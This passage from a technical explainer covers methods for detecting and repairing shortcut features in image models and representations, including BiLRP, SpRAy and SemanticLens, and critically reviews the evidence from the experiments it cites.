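| **NIH (45 without)** | 100% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two classes. The classifier was right about every NIH X-ray, which hid its poor results on the GitHub X-rays without COVID-19. The 40% is 10 of 25 X-rays, so the true rate could be from about 20% to 60%, but even 20% would be too high for a diagnostic tool.

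BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 X-rays to printed text that appeared in both. This affects the classifier directly, because its score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training X-rays:

score = Σᵢ αᵢ (z·zᵢ) + θ

Here zᵢ is the representation of training X-ray i, and αᵢ and θ are numbers the classifier learned. LRP maps of the score again highlighted printed annotations. For X-rays without COVID-19, the annotations were usually in the upper right corner.

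Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the false positives to the difference between the two sources. The NIH hospital supplied 94% of the training X-rays without COVID-19, so the classifier linked that hospital's annotations with the absence of the disease. The GitHub X-rays have different annotations, so the classifier was less likely to label them negative.

A t-SNE plot coloured by source also showed that the representations reflected the source more than the disease. Unlike BiLRP, this plot required a record of each input's source.

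The evidence that text is the cause is suggestive but incomplete. The preprint shows selected pairs and doesn't report how many similarities depended mainly on text. The team also didn't black out the text and measure how much this reduced false positives. The sources probably differ in other ways, including their scanners and patients.

BIFOLD, the institute where several of the researchers work, attributes PubMedCLIP's reliance on text to CLIP in its summary, *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*. If that is correct, any other model built on CLIP might also rely on text.

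### Logos on trucks

The team next tested CLIP itself, along with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which are trained to produce similar representations for two altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops. They trained a linear classifier on each model's representations to distinguish eight ImageNet classes of truck. For two pictures of garbage trucks, much of the similarity in CLIP came from a logo in the lower left corner of both, while in SimCLR and Barlow Twins it came from the trucks.

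To confirm this, the team added such a logo to all 400 test pictures:

| Model | Original pictures | Logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| **CLIP** | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| **SimCLR** | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| **Barlow Twins** | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| **Network trained on labels** | 83.8% | 83.2% |

CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, or only 18 pictures, but its mistakes followed a clear pattern. In 43 of its 78 errors on pictures with the logo, it called another truck a garbage truck. For the other models, that mistake made up less than 15% of errors. This is much better evidence than the X-ray maps, because the team changed only the logo. The text of the preprint's supplement gives slightly different original accuracies, such as 86.6% for CLIP, but the supplement's tables agree with the main paper.

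### People holding fish

For the 16 kinds of fish in ImageNet, BiLRP often attributed the similarity between images to the person holding the fish. In CLIP the similarity came mainly from the face, and in SimCLR and Barlow Twins from the body. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that cropping explains the reliance on the body. A person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops of it, so recognising the person is enough to match the crops.

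The team used an object detector to find the pictures with people, then gave the classes more equal weight, since people appear mostly with certain kinds of fish:

| Model | All pictures | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP** | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| **SimCLR** | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| **Barlow Twins** | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| **Network trained on labels** | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

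Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse on pictures with people than on pictures without. The preprint emphasises the drops for both SimCLR and Barlow Twins on pictures with people, but SimCLR did equally badly on pictures without people, and the network trained on labels had a larger drop there than SimCLR. Both subsets may be harder because a person in the picture normally narrows down the kind of fish, and this clue is useless when every picture has a person or none does. The different mix of classes may also have made them harder.

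The errors are more informative than the accuracies. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified pictures with people, they chose one of the six fish that people most often hold more than 70% of the time, compared with 55% for the network trained on labels. This fits the BiLRP maps well, though the network trained on labels also had the problem.

### Removing the text detectors from CLIP

A fault in a representation can be repaired in each downstream model or once in the representation itself. Kauffmann and colleagues prefer the latter, because every new downstream model would otherwise need its own repair. Each layer of an image network produces many *feature maps*, grids that record where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. The team found the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text and removed them:

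| Feature maps removed | Original trucks | Trucks with logo |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| **1** | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| **2** | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| **5** | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| **10** | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| **20** | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five almost eliminated the effect of the logo without reducing accuracy. Removing ten worked equally well, so the number doesn't have to be exactly right, but removing 20 discarded useful information.

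This is an impressive result for such a simple change, but the preprint reports it only for trucks, not for the fish or for the COVID-19 X-rays, where it would matter most. A model without its text detectors would also presumably be worse at tasks that require reading, such as sorting photographs of road signs, so one repaired representation may not suit every downstream model.

### Why a product counts as unusual

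*Anomaly detection* means finding inputs that differ from normal ones, such as defective products on an assembly line. Defects are rare and varied, so the model usually sees only normal products in training. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector called D2Neighbors, which compares a new picture x with the training pictures u₁, u₂ and so on, pixel by pixel:

score = soft minimum over j of |x − uⱼ|²

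The soft minimum depends mainly on the nearest training pictures. To explain a score, LRP first divides it among the training pictures, giving the most to the nearest. It then divides each picture's share among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences.

The heat maps mostly highlighted the defects, but some of the score came from the background. To find out why, the team also divided the scores by frequency. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes in brightness across a picture, and high frequencies to changes from one pixel to the next, such as noise.

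Two pixels are enough to show how this works. Suppose the new picture differs from its nearest neighbour by (2, 2), so both pixels are brighter. A second picture differs by (2, −2), so one pixel is brighter and the other darker. The squared distance is 8 in both cases, and each pixel contributes 4, so the heat maps are the same. Now describe the differences by two patterns instead, v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 for overall brightness and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2 for contrast between neighbours. The contribution of a pattern is

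(vₖ·Δ)²

where Δ is the list of differences. For the first picture, overall brightness contributes 8 and contrast 0. For the second, it is the reverse.

Representing a picture fully takes as many patterns as it has pixels. The team used the patterns of the discrete cosine transform, which is also common in image compression. Converting a picture to these patterns and back leaves it unchanged, so the detector's scores stay the same. The contribution of pixel i at frequency k is Δᵢvₖᵢ(vₖ·Δ), where vₖᵢ is the value of pattern k at pixel i. Summing over all frequencies gives the ordinary heat map, and summing over all pixels gives each frequency's contribution.

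These maps showed that the true defects were mostly in the middle frequencies, while the background contributed largely through high-frequency details such as specks on a pill, stripes in wood and toothbrush bristles.

### Better pictures, more missed defects

If a detector depends on fine noise, its scores should change when the noise disappears. To test this, the team shrank the pictures with a better resizing method that smooths neighbouring pixels (antialiasing). They changed only the test pictures, as might happen if a factory updated its software.

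The F1 score combines the share of flagged products that are defective with the share of defective products that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. On the original pictures, D2Neighbors had an F1 score of 0.92 and missed 4% of the defective products. With the better resizing, its score fell to 0.80 and it missed 26%.

Suppose noise adds 6 to every product's score, a defect adds another 3, and the detector flags scores above 8. A defective product scores 9 and is flagged. If smoother pictures reduce the noise to 2, the same product scores only 5 and passes. A new threshold of 4 would separate the products again, so resetting the threshold after changing the software might recover part of the real loss. But someone would first have to notice the problem, which is hard because fewer alarms make it look as though production has improved.

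The repair was to blur every picture slightly, both in training and in use, so that the detector never saw the high frequencies:

| Detector | Original pictures | Better resizing | With blur, original | With blur, better resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D2Neighbors** | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| **D2Neighbors, absolute differences** | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| **D2Neighbors, fourth powers** | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
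| **PatchCore** | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The second and third rows replace the squared differences with absolute differences and with PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares the outputs of a pre-trained network. Absolute differences give more weight to small differences across the whole picture, and this version lost the most accuracy. PatchCore also lost accuracy. It did worst on toothbrushes, where its score fell from 0.89 to 0.64. After blurring, it scored 0.98 with the better resizing.

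The averages cover only five of the dataset's fifteen products, chosen because D2Neighbors did well on them. Blurring could also hide very fine scratches, so a factory would have to test it on its own defects.

### Comparing explanations with the marked defects

For products with marked defects, researchers can compare heat maps with the correct answer. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, defined a "Clever Hans score" as

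detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the AUROC, and explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heat map and the marked defect. On wood images, a detector similar to D2Neighbors had a detection accuracy of 95% but an explanation accuracy of only 32%. Its Clever Hans score, the difference between the two, was 63%. Most of its evidence came from the grain of the wood, not from the small holes, the real defects.

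This score is convenient for ranking suspicious cases, but it subtracts two measures on different scales. A sound detector that recognised each defect by its edge could still match the marked area poorly. A faulty heat map would also raise the score.

### Does the training method matter more than the data?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these effects come less from the data than from the way the models learn. In the abstract of the journal version, they call the models' built-in tendencies "a primary source" of the effects.

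The comparison between CLIP and the other two models doesn't establish this, because both the method and the training data differ. CLIP, which relied on the logo, learned from captioned pictures on the internet, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which did not rely on it, learned from ImageNet.

The network trained on labels is a fairer comparison for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, because it has the same architecture and learned from the same photographs. Its similarities depended more on the fish than theirs did. *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) also compared three networks trained on ImageNet by different methods. For a picture with one bird in front of another, all three representations depended on the bird in front, but SimCLR's barely depended on the one behind. So the training method can change which features matter even when the pictures are the same.

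None of these comparisons keeps the method fixed and changes the data, so they can't show whether the method or the data matters more. Training two methods on each of two collections would test this directly. The data clearly played a part in the X-ray experiment, where every NIH X-ray was negative, and in the truck experiment, where the logo misled the classifier only after training pictures had linked the logo with garbage trucks.

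The argument is more convincing for anomaly detection. D2Neighbors simply stores normal pictures, so it has no way of learning to ignore a pixel. Kauffmann and colleagues showed in 2020 why more pictures may not help such a detector. In data with many dimensions, a new picture is almost equally far from all the training pictures, so the soft minimum behaves like an average. The average squared distance to the training pictures is

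|x − ū|² + a constant

where ū is the average training picture. An average of many wooden boards has almost no visible grain. The grain of any new board therefore differs from it, however many boards the detector has stored. Even here, though, the noise that misled D2Neighbors came partly from the crude resizing of the pictures, which is a property of the data.

### Explaining one representation without labels

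BiLRP explains a pair of inputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar's label-free attribution explains a single one. It fixes the representation f(x) of the input and defines an ordinary score for any other input x̃:

g(x̃) = f(x)·f(x̃)

Standard attribution methods can then explain this score at x̃ = x. In the text model, an X-ray with both features has f(x) = (1, 3), so g = 1·o + 9·t and the mark again contributes 9 of the 10. With suitable methods, the contributions add up to |f(x)|² minus a constant that depends on the reference point. This takes less compute than BiLRP because it explains one score instead of hundreds, but it can't show which features of two different inputs match.

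Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method with a version of pixel-flipping. Replacing the pixels that contributed most moved the representation much further than replacing random ones. They then compared four encoders for handwritten digits, three trained without labels on different tasks and one trained to classify the digits. The correlations between their heat maps were 0.31 to 0.44. All four encoders had learned from the same images, so these low correlations are further evidence that the training task affects which features matter.

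### Hiding parts of the input

RELAX needs no access to the inside of the model. It hides random parts of a picture, computes the representation of what remains, and compares it with the original by cosine similarity. The importance of a pixel is

R = (1/N) Σₙ sₙ mₙ

where N is the number of masks, sₙ is the similarity with mask n, and mₙ is 1 if the mask leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, with values in between at the edges. In the text model, hiding the mark lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.32, while hiding the opacity lowers it only to 0.95. RELAX also reports how much the similarities vary for each pixel, as a measure of uncertainty.

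Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with a probability of 99%. Their formula requires about 26,500 masks for that: N ≥ −ln(δ/2)/(2t²), where t is the error and δ the chance of exceeding it. With 3,000 masks, it guarantees an error below about 0.03 with the same probability. The real error may well be smaller, and *REPEAT* (2024), a follow-up, derives a bound that requires fewer masks.

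In a study with 13 people and ten pictures, RELAX and its variant together received 108 of 130 votes for the best explanation. RELAX also did better than three simpler methods at highlighting the objects in photographs. Neither result is much evidence that RELAX can reveal unwanted features. If a representation depended on a logo, a correct heat map would highlight the logo and so score badly on a test that rewards highlighting the object. Small marks are also a problem because RELAX builds its masks from a 7 × 7 grid, with each cell about 32 pixels wide.

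### Matching words with words and image regions

*Integrated Jacobians* explain similarities in pairs, as BiLRP does, but with gradients instead of LRP. A *Jacobian* is a table of the rates at which each number in a representation changes with each input feature. The method averages these rates along a path from an uninformative reference input to the real one. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), which applies it to models like CLIP, gives the formula as

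similarity ≈ Σᵢⱼ (s − r)ᵢ (Σₖ JᵢₖJ′ₖⱼ) (t − r′)ⱼ

Here s and t are the two inputs, r and r′ are their references, and J and J′ are the averaged tables.

Opitz and colleagues compare the two approaches for text. Both need a backward pass for every number in each representation, so comparing two texts represented by 768 numbers each takes 1,536 passes. Integrated Jacobians have an exact version, whose contributions must add up to the similarity. In one example with a similarity of 0.618, the error was 0.001. But the exact version requires training the model further, so the explanation describes a slightly different model. An approximate version works on existing models unchanged.

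For a caption and an image, this kind of method can show which words matched which regions. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) lets a user select part of a caption to see the matching image regions, or select a region to see the matching words. Someone who suspected that CLIP was using a logo could select the logo and see which words it matched.

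*Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach, making one heat map for the image and another for the caption. For "A dog is playing with frisbee", the maps highlight the dog and the frisbee in the picture and the corresponding words in the caption. Like the heat maps of models A and B, they don't show whether the word "dog" matched the dog in the picture.

A newer alternative hides parts of both inputs. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies it to a medical image-and-text model. The method hides random sets of image patches and words, records the similarity each time, and fits the formula

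similarity ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The sums cover the visible patches and words. Each eᵢ is the effect of one part alone, and each eᵢⱼ is the extra effect of two parts together. These terms distinguish a text mark that raises the similarity with any caption from one that matches a particular word. Effects that require three or more parts have no term, so the fit assigns them to smaller combinations or leaves them out.

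Opitz and colleagues caution that none of these methods guarantees a faithful explanation, and recommend treating each as a separate piece of evidence. As an example of a fault that several kinds of evidence support, they give poor handling of negation. Explanations of similarity scores suggested that text models largely ignore negation, and in another test, most search models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation. A search for reports of pneumonia could therefore return reports that say "no pneumonia".

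## Grouping explanations to find what a model relies on across a dataset

A heat map explains one output for one input. Suppose a classifier recognises a fifth of all horse pictures by a copyright tag and the rest by the horse. Someone who looks at the heat maps for five random horse pictures has a 33% chance of missing the tag. Even if they see it, they can't tell whether the classifier uses it for 1% of the pictures or for half of them.

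Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy) in 2019. It groups the heat maps of a whole dataset. If a model relies on the same thing in two pictures, their heat maps should look alike, so each group points to a *strategy*, one of the ways the model reaches its output.

The method works with any score that a heat map can explain. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to image classifiers and game-playing networks, but someone checking a representation could also use it on the evidence for a cluster.

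### From heat maps to groups

The analysis usually covers one class at a time:

1. Compute a heat map for every input, for example with LRP.
2. Shrink all heat maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each heat map to its k nearest neighbours. They set k to the logarithm of the number of heat maps, which is about 5 for 100 heat maps.
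4. Compute the eigenvalues of this network and look for a jump, which suggests how many groups there are.
5. Cluster the heat maps, using the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues.
6. Draw the result with t-SNE, and open examples from each group by hand.

The eigenvalues in step 4 come from a table L = D − W. In W, an entry is 1 if two heat maps are linked and 0 if not. D holds each heat map's number of links on its diagonal. An eigenvector of L assigns a number vᵢ to every heat map, and its eigenvalue is

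λ = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)² / Σ vᵢ²

where the upper sum runs over all linked pairs. The eigenvalue is small if linked heat maps have nearly the same number. One eigenvalue is always 0, because giving every heat map the same number makes all the differences 0. If the network consists of two unconnected parts, each part can have its own number, so a second eigenvalue is also 0.

In an example with six heat maps of X-rays, three highlight the lungs and three highlight a text mark, and each map is linked to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. If a single link is added between a lung map and a mark map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56, and the jump is still easy to see. The eigenvector for 0.44 has the entries 1, 1 and 0.56 for the lung maps and −0.56, −1 and −1 for the mark maps, which k-means can separate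 easily.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version of L that adjusts for the number of links, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The original case used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. On horses, the neural network had an average precision of 82% and the Fisher vector classifier 80%, so the scores gave little reason to distrust either.

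Individual heat maps had already shown that the Fisher vector classifier relied on a copyright tag, which appeared near the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the team cut the tag out of a picture, and it labelled a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network's output.

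With SpRAy, the team found four groups among the Fisher vector heat maps:

- a horse and its rider
- the tag in portrait pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- the tag in landscape pictures

The tag probably forms two groups because the shrunken heat maps record position, and the tag is in a different place in portrait and landscape pictures. A single feature can therefore form more than one group. The eigenvalues for the photographs themselves suggested only one group. Clustering the photographs would not have revealed the tag, which covers few pixels.

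The team already knew about the tag when it ran this test. The result for aeroplanes is better evidence, because the problem there had gone unnoticed in a manual inspection of heat maps from all 20 classes. SpRAy revealed a small group of aeroplane pictures in which the neural network relied on the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square pictures, so the team had padded wide photographs by repeating their edge pixels, which usually adds a plain blue strip above and below an aeroplane.

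To confirm the suspicion, they made the pictures square in other ways, using mirroring, cropping, random colours and random noise. All of these lowered the aeroplane score on average, and noise lowered it most. Plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score of pictures without aeroplanes. The strips could cause false alarms in a camera pointed at the sky, although the network did not depend mainly on them.

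### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

Reading the eigenvalues of each class by hand is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore gave each class a separability score. They clustered the class's heat maps in several ways, measured how far apart the clusters were compared with the spread inside them, and averaged the results. A high score means that some heat maps differ clearly from the rest.

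The class "laptop" stood out because it contains many near-copies of one picture. The team also found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, the class in which Kauffmann and colleagues later found that CLIP relied on a logo. In one group for the class "stole", a kind of shawl, the model relied on the heads of mannequins. Pictures of cartons had two different watermarks.

To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked for suspicious features in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 others. Within the top 20, higher scores predicted well which classes had such features. In the other two sets, the score predicted this little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-ranked classes had suspicious features. The test is rough because the team decided for themselves what counted as suspicious.

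One test of SpRAy used handwritten digits with colour added as a known cue. For each digit from 0 to 9, a separate network was trained with 20% of that digit's training images coloured. SpRAy clearly separated the coloured images for six of the ten digits. In some of the other cases, the network had barely learned the colour. But the network for the digit 8 had learned it, since it often mistook other coloured digits for an 8. Its separability score was still close to 0, so a low score doesn't rule out that a network relies on such a cue for that class.

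A high score also doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third showed a likely shortcut, men's bare chests.

Anders and colleagues also tried looking for outliers in a network's internal outputs, without heat maps. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in another dataset. A standard outlier score detected the altered pictures barely better than chance. Each of these pictures still showed an aeroplane, so the network may have made little use of the patch. The score worked perfectly when they instead put the patch on pictures of other things and relabelled those as aeroplanes, because the patch was then the only sign of the label.

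### SpRAy's own groups need checking

SpRAy clusters heat maps and often plots them with t-SNE, so it shares the weaknesses of both. t-SNE may exaggerate the gaps between groups, and people can misname a group of heat maps as easily as a group of images. A group is worth reporting only if it still appears with a different k, grid and attribution setting. It also helps to check how often the suspected feature occurs outside the group.

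A strategy that the model uses on every input doesn't form a separate group. If every pneumonia X-ray had a text mark and all the heat maps highlighted it, there would be no jump in the eigenvalues to indicate separate groups. Researchers should therefore look at a few heat maps even when the eigenvalues show no jump.

Very small groups are also hard to separate. When each heat map is linked to its five nearest neighbours (k = 5), a group of five can't be fully separated from the rest, because each member has only four others in its group and must take its fifth neighbour from outside. The five pneumonia X-rays that lack the mark in the invented collection would be a group of this size.

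### Can SpRAy recover groups that are already known?

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under deliberately difficult conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, from scratch on each of five image datasets. Each dataset has a feature to recognise and an unwanted feature that correlates with it.

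| Dataset | Feature to recognise | Unwanted feature | Validation accuracy | Group average on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Squares** | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% |
| **Smiling** | Whether a celebrity is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% |
| **Blond** | Whether a celebrity is blond | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% |
| **Camelyon17** | Breast cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% |
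| **Follicles** | Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 89.3% | 72.5% |

The two classes and the two values of the unwanted feature make four groups. The last column shows the average of the four groups' accuracies, so rare groups count as much as common ones.

Every dataset except Follicles has two versions. In the symmetric version, which the table shows, 98% of each class has the usual value of the unwanted feature and 2% has the other. In the asymmetric version, only one class has this imbalance. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, so a minority group has eight images for training and two for validation. Follicles has 1,507 images with a milder, natural imbalance.

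Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to sort the training and validation images into the four groups. The table gives the share of images in each SpRAy group that really belonged there:

| Dataset | Larger groups | Minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Squares, symmetric** | 100%, 99.8% | 100%, 82% |
| **Squares, asymmetric** | 99%, 98%, 99.8% | 100% |
| **Smiling, symmetric** | 99%, 99% | 20%, 58% |
| **Camelyon17, asymmetric** | 71%, 65%, 99.8% | 82% |
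| **Follicles** | 87%, 97% | 76%, 63% |

They obtained no usable groups for either version of Blond or for the asymmetric version of Smiling. (The paper's text lists the symmetric version of Smiling as the failure, but the tables show it was the asymmetric one.) On symmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy worked for only one of the two classes.

Putting every image of a class in its majority group would already be 98% correct, so the high figures for the larger groups are little evidence that SpRAy can separate the groups. Its results on the minority groups are more informative. In one class of Smiling, a minority group had ten members. SpRAy put 30 images in it, and only six of them belonged there.

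Even these results overstate how well the method works, because Delzer and Bender knew which feature they were looking for and tried many settings until the groups matched it. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they outlined clusters by hand in t-SNE and UMAP plots. They doubt that someone who didn't know the feature could get the same results.

### Why the groups were hard to find

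SpRAy worked best when the unwanted feature was simple, such as background brightness, which looks much the same in every picture. Gender was harder because a network can recognise it from hair, make-up, a beard or the shape of a chin, and each of these produces a different heat map. The watermark was harder to detect than the horse classifier's copyright tag because every picture had a watermark and only its opacity varied. A minority group of ten varied images may have had no common pattern to find.

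Other features also interfered with the grouping. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital have a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped these together instead of separating the hospitals by colour. On Blond, it often grouped images by background colour.

Delzer and Bender needed labels for one particular feature, so they count these groups as failures. The groups would be useful leads for someone looking for unknown shortcuts, although nobody tested whether the networks relied on the black bar or the background.

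The layer at which relevance was computed mattered most. For Squares it had to be in the middle of the network, while for the other datasets it usually had to be near the end. Settings could not be chosen by how the heat maps looked, because clear heat maps often led to poor groups on the celebrity pictures, and worse-looking ones often led to good groups on Squares. SpRAy needs heat maps that are consistent within a group and different between groups, even if they are hard to read.

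### Repairing the networks with true and recovered groups

The groups matter because many repair methods need to know which images have the unwanted feature. Delzer and Bender compared five methods:

- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does worst.
- **P-ClArC** estimates the direction in a layer that corresponds to the unwanted feature and removes it.
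- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty for reacting to that direction.
- **CFKD** alters images until the network changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the true class is still the same, the altered image joins the training data with its old label.

CFKD needs no group labels. The next table gives the group average on test images. Where a slash separates two figures, the first was obtained with the true groups and the second with the groups from SpRAy.

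| Dataset | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Squares, symmetric** | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| **Squares, asymmetric** | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| **Smiling, symmetric** | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| **Camelyon17, asymmetric** | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
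| **Follicles** | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Using SpRAy's groups instead of the true ones lowered DFR's score by an average of 3.9 points over these five rows, P-ClArC's by 3.2, RR-ClArC's by 3.4 and Group DRO's by 0.8. The repairs still helped, except for RR-ClArC on Follicles, which left the network worse than before.

CFKD did best on six of the nine dataset versions, including both versions of Blond, where the other methods achieved little. But the comparison favours CFKD. A network trained on balanced data replaced the human expert as teacher, which gave CFKD information that the other methods did not have. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that its network had usually memorised. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD.

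Even CFKD left serious faults. On symmetric Smiling, its accuracy in the worst group was only 51%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it made no improvement on average, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. Delzer and Bender could not determine why, because judging the altered tissue images takes expert knowledge.

### Two validation images are too few to choose a model

Some of the differences in the table are the opposite of what one would expect. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 7 points higher with SpRAy's groups than with the true groups, though the two were almost identical. Delzer and Bender attribute this to how they had to choose settings. For P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, they tried many combinations and kept the one with the best group average on the validation images, where most minority groups had only two images.

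If a group has two images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A model that classifies half of such images correctly has a 25% chance of getting both right. If someone tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 99.7%. Trying more settings therefore makes people more likely to pick one that did well by luck.

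On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC worked best at layer 6 on the test images but at layer 1 on the validation images. On Follicles, the team chose a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% on the test images, while a version that differed in one setting would have scored 81.1%.

Wrong group labels made it even harder to choose a model. On symmetric Smiling, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's groups produced a model about as good as the best one with the true groups, but that model ranked only twelfth on the validation images because of mislabelling.

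Simpler methods such as Group DRO have fewer settings, so there are fewer chances to pick a model that scored well by luck. But collecting more minority images for validation is a better remedy. With 50 images in a group, the standard error of the group's accuracy is at most about 7 percentage points. The study covers only one network architecture and one known unwanted feature per dataset, so its ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere, but accuracy measured on only two images is unreliable for any architecture or dataset.

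### From pixels to internal components

Pixel heat maps are a poor way to show features with no fixed location, such as a colour cast. Attribution can instead divide the output among components inside the network. Each component then needs a name, and a network can have thousands, which is too many to name by hand.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automates the naming with a second model, giving every neuron a vector in that model's representation space. People can then search the neurons, compare them across networks, or check them against the concepts they expect.

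Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, extended this approach to CLIP, whose own neurons are hard to interpret. They trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 components on CLIP's last layer, with at most 64 active for any image. Their check has four steps:

1. Find the images that activate a component most, and average their representations in the second model, a small version of CLIP.
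2. Compare this average x̄ with the representation t of each word on a list, such as the names of objects:

   s = cos(x̄, t) − cos(x̄, t₀)

   Here cos is the cosine similarity and t₀ represents an empty text. The word with the highest s becomes the component's name.
3. Estimate how much the component contributes to the similarity y between an image and a text:

   R = a · ∂y/∂a

   Here a is the component's activation and ∂y/∂a is the rate at which y changes with it. R approximates the drop in y if the component were switched off.
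4. Flag components with a high R and a low s, which matter to the output but match no expected word. Also flag those that matter much more than usual:

   z = (R − μ) / σ > 3

   Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of R over reference images, such as the training images of the class.

If a component has an activation of 2 and y rises by 0.03 per unit of activation, its contribution R is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. If its usual contribution is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01, then z is (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.01 = 5, so someone should look at that component.

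To test step 3, the team switched off components in order of R. CLIP's output fell faster than it did with the alternative orderings, which suggests that R measures real influence. The names are less certain because most components responded to images with little visible in common, although the strongly active ones were usually clearer.

Dreyer and colleagues inspected the flagged components by hand and counted more than 220 failures of four kinds. The failures came from words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound names (such as "Egyptian cat"), text in the picture, and objects that often appear together.

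They also compared two ways of using CLIP. Matching images with class names was more vulnerable to ambiguous words and printed text, while training a linear classifier on CLIP's representations was more vulnerable to accidental correlations in the training data. A downstream model can therefore strengthen an unwanted feature that matters less in the representation itself.

### Red skin and melanoma

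Dreyer and colleagues examined one such downstream model, a linear classifier they trained to detect melanoma using representations from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin images. Two of the most influential components for "not melanoma" responded to red or pink skin in the background, though they contributed only 4.9% and 2.8% of the output on average.

But when the team made the images redder, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, so it missed about twice as many. Its accuracy on other images rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the components' names.

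To repair the classifier, they retrained it while adding random amounts of the red component to the representations, so that this component no longer predicted the label. Extra red then lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5 points instead of 21.

After the repair, the red component counted slightly towards melanoma. That could be correct, because some melanomas are red or pink. But the model shouldn't rely on redness in the surrounding skin, and a component's name doesn't show whether it responds to redness there or in the lesion.

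### When the second model has the same flaw

Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the model they use for naming may have its own accidental correlations and trouble with ambiguous words. It is also a version of CLIP, so it may well share flaws with the model under test. If both models associate a printed text mark with pneumonia, a component that responds to the mark could be named "pneumonia", match the expected concept and pass the check.

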